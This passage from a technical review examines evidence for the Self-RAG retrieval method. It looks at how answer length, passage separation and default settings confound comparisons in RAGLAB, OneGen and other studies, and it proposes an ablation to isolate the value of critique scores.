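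The prompts also encouraged answers of different lengths. For ordinary retrieval, Zhang and colleagues told the model to answer "more succinctly and professionally", while Self-RAG's prompt contained only the request. A longer answer is more likely to include the reference answer, so this difference may have raised Self-RAG's match accuracy relative to the ordinary model's.

Without retrieval, the larger Self-RAG model scored 4.4 points higher than the ordinary model on PopQA. With constant retrieval, it scored 5.6 points higher than ordinary retrieval. Most of that lead therefore existed when the program had no passages to choose from, and longer answers may explain part of it.

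Self-RAG's biggest advantage in RAGLAB is 18.4 points on ASQA, using a measure on which longer answers tend to score higher. Self-RAG's search can keep adding short answers over up to seven segments, while the ordinary model is prompted to be brief. Zhang and colleagues do not report answer lengths or citation scores, so it is unclear how much of the gain comes from better evidence and how much from longer answers.

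Comparing how much retrieval changes each system's score is a fairer way to assess how well it uses passages. On all ten datasets, the larger Self-RAG model gained more, or lost less, from constant retrieval than the ordinary model did from retrieval. The average change was +6.5 points for Self-RAG and +1.4 for the ordinary model.

Length matters least on the four datasets with fixed answer options:

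| Dataset | Change with retrieval, ordinary | Change with retrieval, Self-RAG |
|---|---|---|
| ARC-Challenge | −1.0 | −0.6 |
| MMLU | −2.8 | +0.2 |
| PubHealth | −2.0 | −1.0 |
| StrategyQA | −7.0 | −1.4 |

Self-RAG scores 2.5 points higher on average. Its advantage here came mainly from avoiding harm from retrieved passages. On three of these four datasets, the ordinary model without retrieval still scored highest.

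This comparison supports Self-RAG's way of handling passages, but it does not isolate the effect of the critique scores. The ordinary model read all the passages in one prompt, while Self-RAG wrote a separate answer from each. Separating the passages could help by itself, since a misleading passage then affects only one candidate answer.

### Trying more passages

*OneGen* reports that Self-RAG's accuracy on PopQA and TriviaQA rose with the number of passages, which is better evidence of an ability to choose. That ability could come from any part of the ranking score. Segment probability, which does not require reflection tokens, might favour correct answers on its own, because a model tends to be less certain when a passage lacks the needed information. The relevance score might reject off-topic passages, and the support score might reject answers that go beyond their passages. Increasing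 the number of passages with all the scores switched on cannot separate these possibilities.

The closest direct comparison comes from mR²AG, the system for questions about images. Choosing answers by a trained relevance judgement gave a larger gain over random choice than choosing them by fluency, but the gain from fluency alone was more than half as large. mR²AG had no support token, and its results may not carry over to Self-RAG.

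*OneGen* also provides a check on the original scores:

| System | PopQA | TriviaQA | PubHealth | ARC-Challenge |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Self-RAG, original results | 54.9 | 66.4 | 72.4 | 67.3 |
| Self-RAG, as listed in *OneGen* | 52.5 | 65.0 | 72.2 | 67.3 |
| Self-RAG with OneGen's retrieval | 52.5 | 65.7 | 75.1 | 70.1 |

The scores in the second row are within 2.4 points of the original on every task, so the published performance can be reproduced. The method in the third row keeps Self-RAG's procedure but trains the language model to do its own searching. It gained 2.9 points on PubHealth and 2.8 on ARC-Challenge. In the original ablation, turning off retrieval changed PubHealth accuracy by only half a point, so better passages probably do not explain the gain there. The additional training is a more likely cause.

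Search quality can matter as much as how a program chooses among the results. The same comparison includes GritLM, a 7-billion-parameter model trained both to search and to write. It scored 58.0 on PopQA without reflection tokens, above every Self-RAG result in the table. It did much worse on PubHealth (49.7) and ARC-Challenge (24.5), which depend less on finding a passage that contains the answer.

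The choice of documents, a setting unrelated to token probabilities, may also help explain why PopQA scores vary so much between studies. For open-domain questions, Asai and colleagues added five results from a web search engine to the five from Wikipedia. Zhang and colleagues used Wikipedia alone, with a different retriever. Even their 70-billion-parameter model scored only 45.2% with constant retrieval, well below the original 7-billion-parameter model's 54.9%.

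### The settings that the evidence covers

The main results, the ablation and RAGLAB all start from almost the same default weights, beam width and threshold. The original tests also examine the threshold and the support weight, but none of these experiments shows how the lead over a matched ordinary model changes with the relevance weight, the usefulness weight or the beam width.

Good results with the default settings do not show that the defaults are best, or that Self-RAG depends on them. RAGLAB used the settings from the original work instead of tuning them for Llama 3. A new model may assign quite different probabilities to its reflection tokens, so the same threshold and weights can have different effects. Tuning might have helped the smaller model, but it could not have fixed the poor answers that model gave without retrieval.

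Other libraries of retrieval methods are less suited to answering this question. Zhang and colleagues criticise FlashRAG, which also reimplements published systems, for not using the same generator across methods. If Self-RAG runs on its own fine-tuned model and a competitor runs on another, the difference between their scores may reflect the model as well as the method.

The same problem affects later papers that use Self-RAG as a baseline. *LODESTAR* and *StitchRAG*, both from 2026, compare it with new systems but do not study its settings. The released Self-RAG models are based on Llama 2, from 2023, so a system built on a newer model may score higher for reasons unrelated to retrieval. Some comparisons, such as the one with *ReflectiVA*, also give Self-RAG no separate candidates to rank, so a low score there is weak evidence about the value of critique scores in a full search.

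A direct test would generate one answer from each passage, store all the answers and scores, and then choose among them in different ways:

| Way of choosing | What it would measure |
|---|---|
| The top search result | Ordinary retrieval with one passage |
| Random choice | The average quality of the candidates |
| Segment probability alone | Choice without reflection tokens |
| Segment probability plus one critique score | The value of each judgement on its own |
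| The full ranking score | All the judgements together |

For short answers, this test requires no new training and only one set of generations. The commands that Asai and colleagues released already have separate switches for the support score, the usefulness score and the segment probability, so a user can run much of the test by turning these on and off.

The same test should include Llama2-FT, which would also write one answer per passage and choose the most probable. If it came close to Self-RAG, most of Self-RAG's advantage would come from trying several passages. If it fell well short even when Self-RAG also chose by segment probability alone, the gap would exist because training with passages had taught Self-RAG to write better answers. Only the further improvement from adding the critique scores would show how much the trained judgements contribute to the choice.
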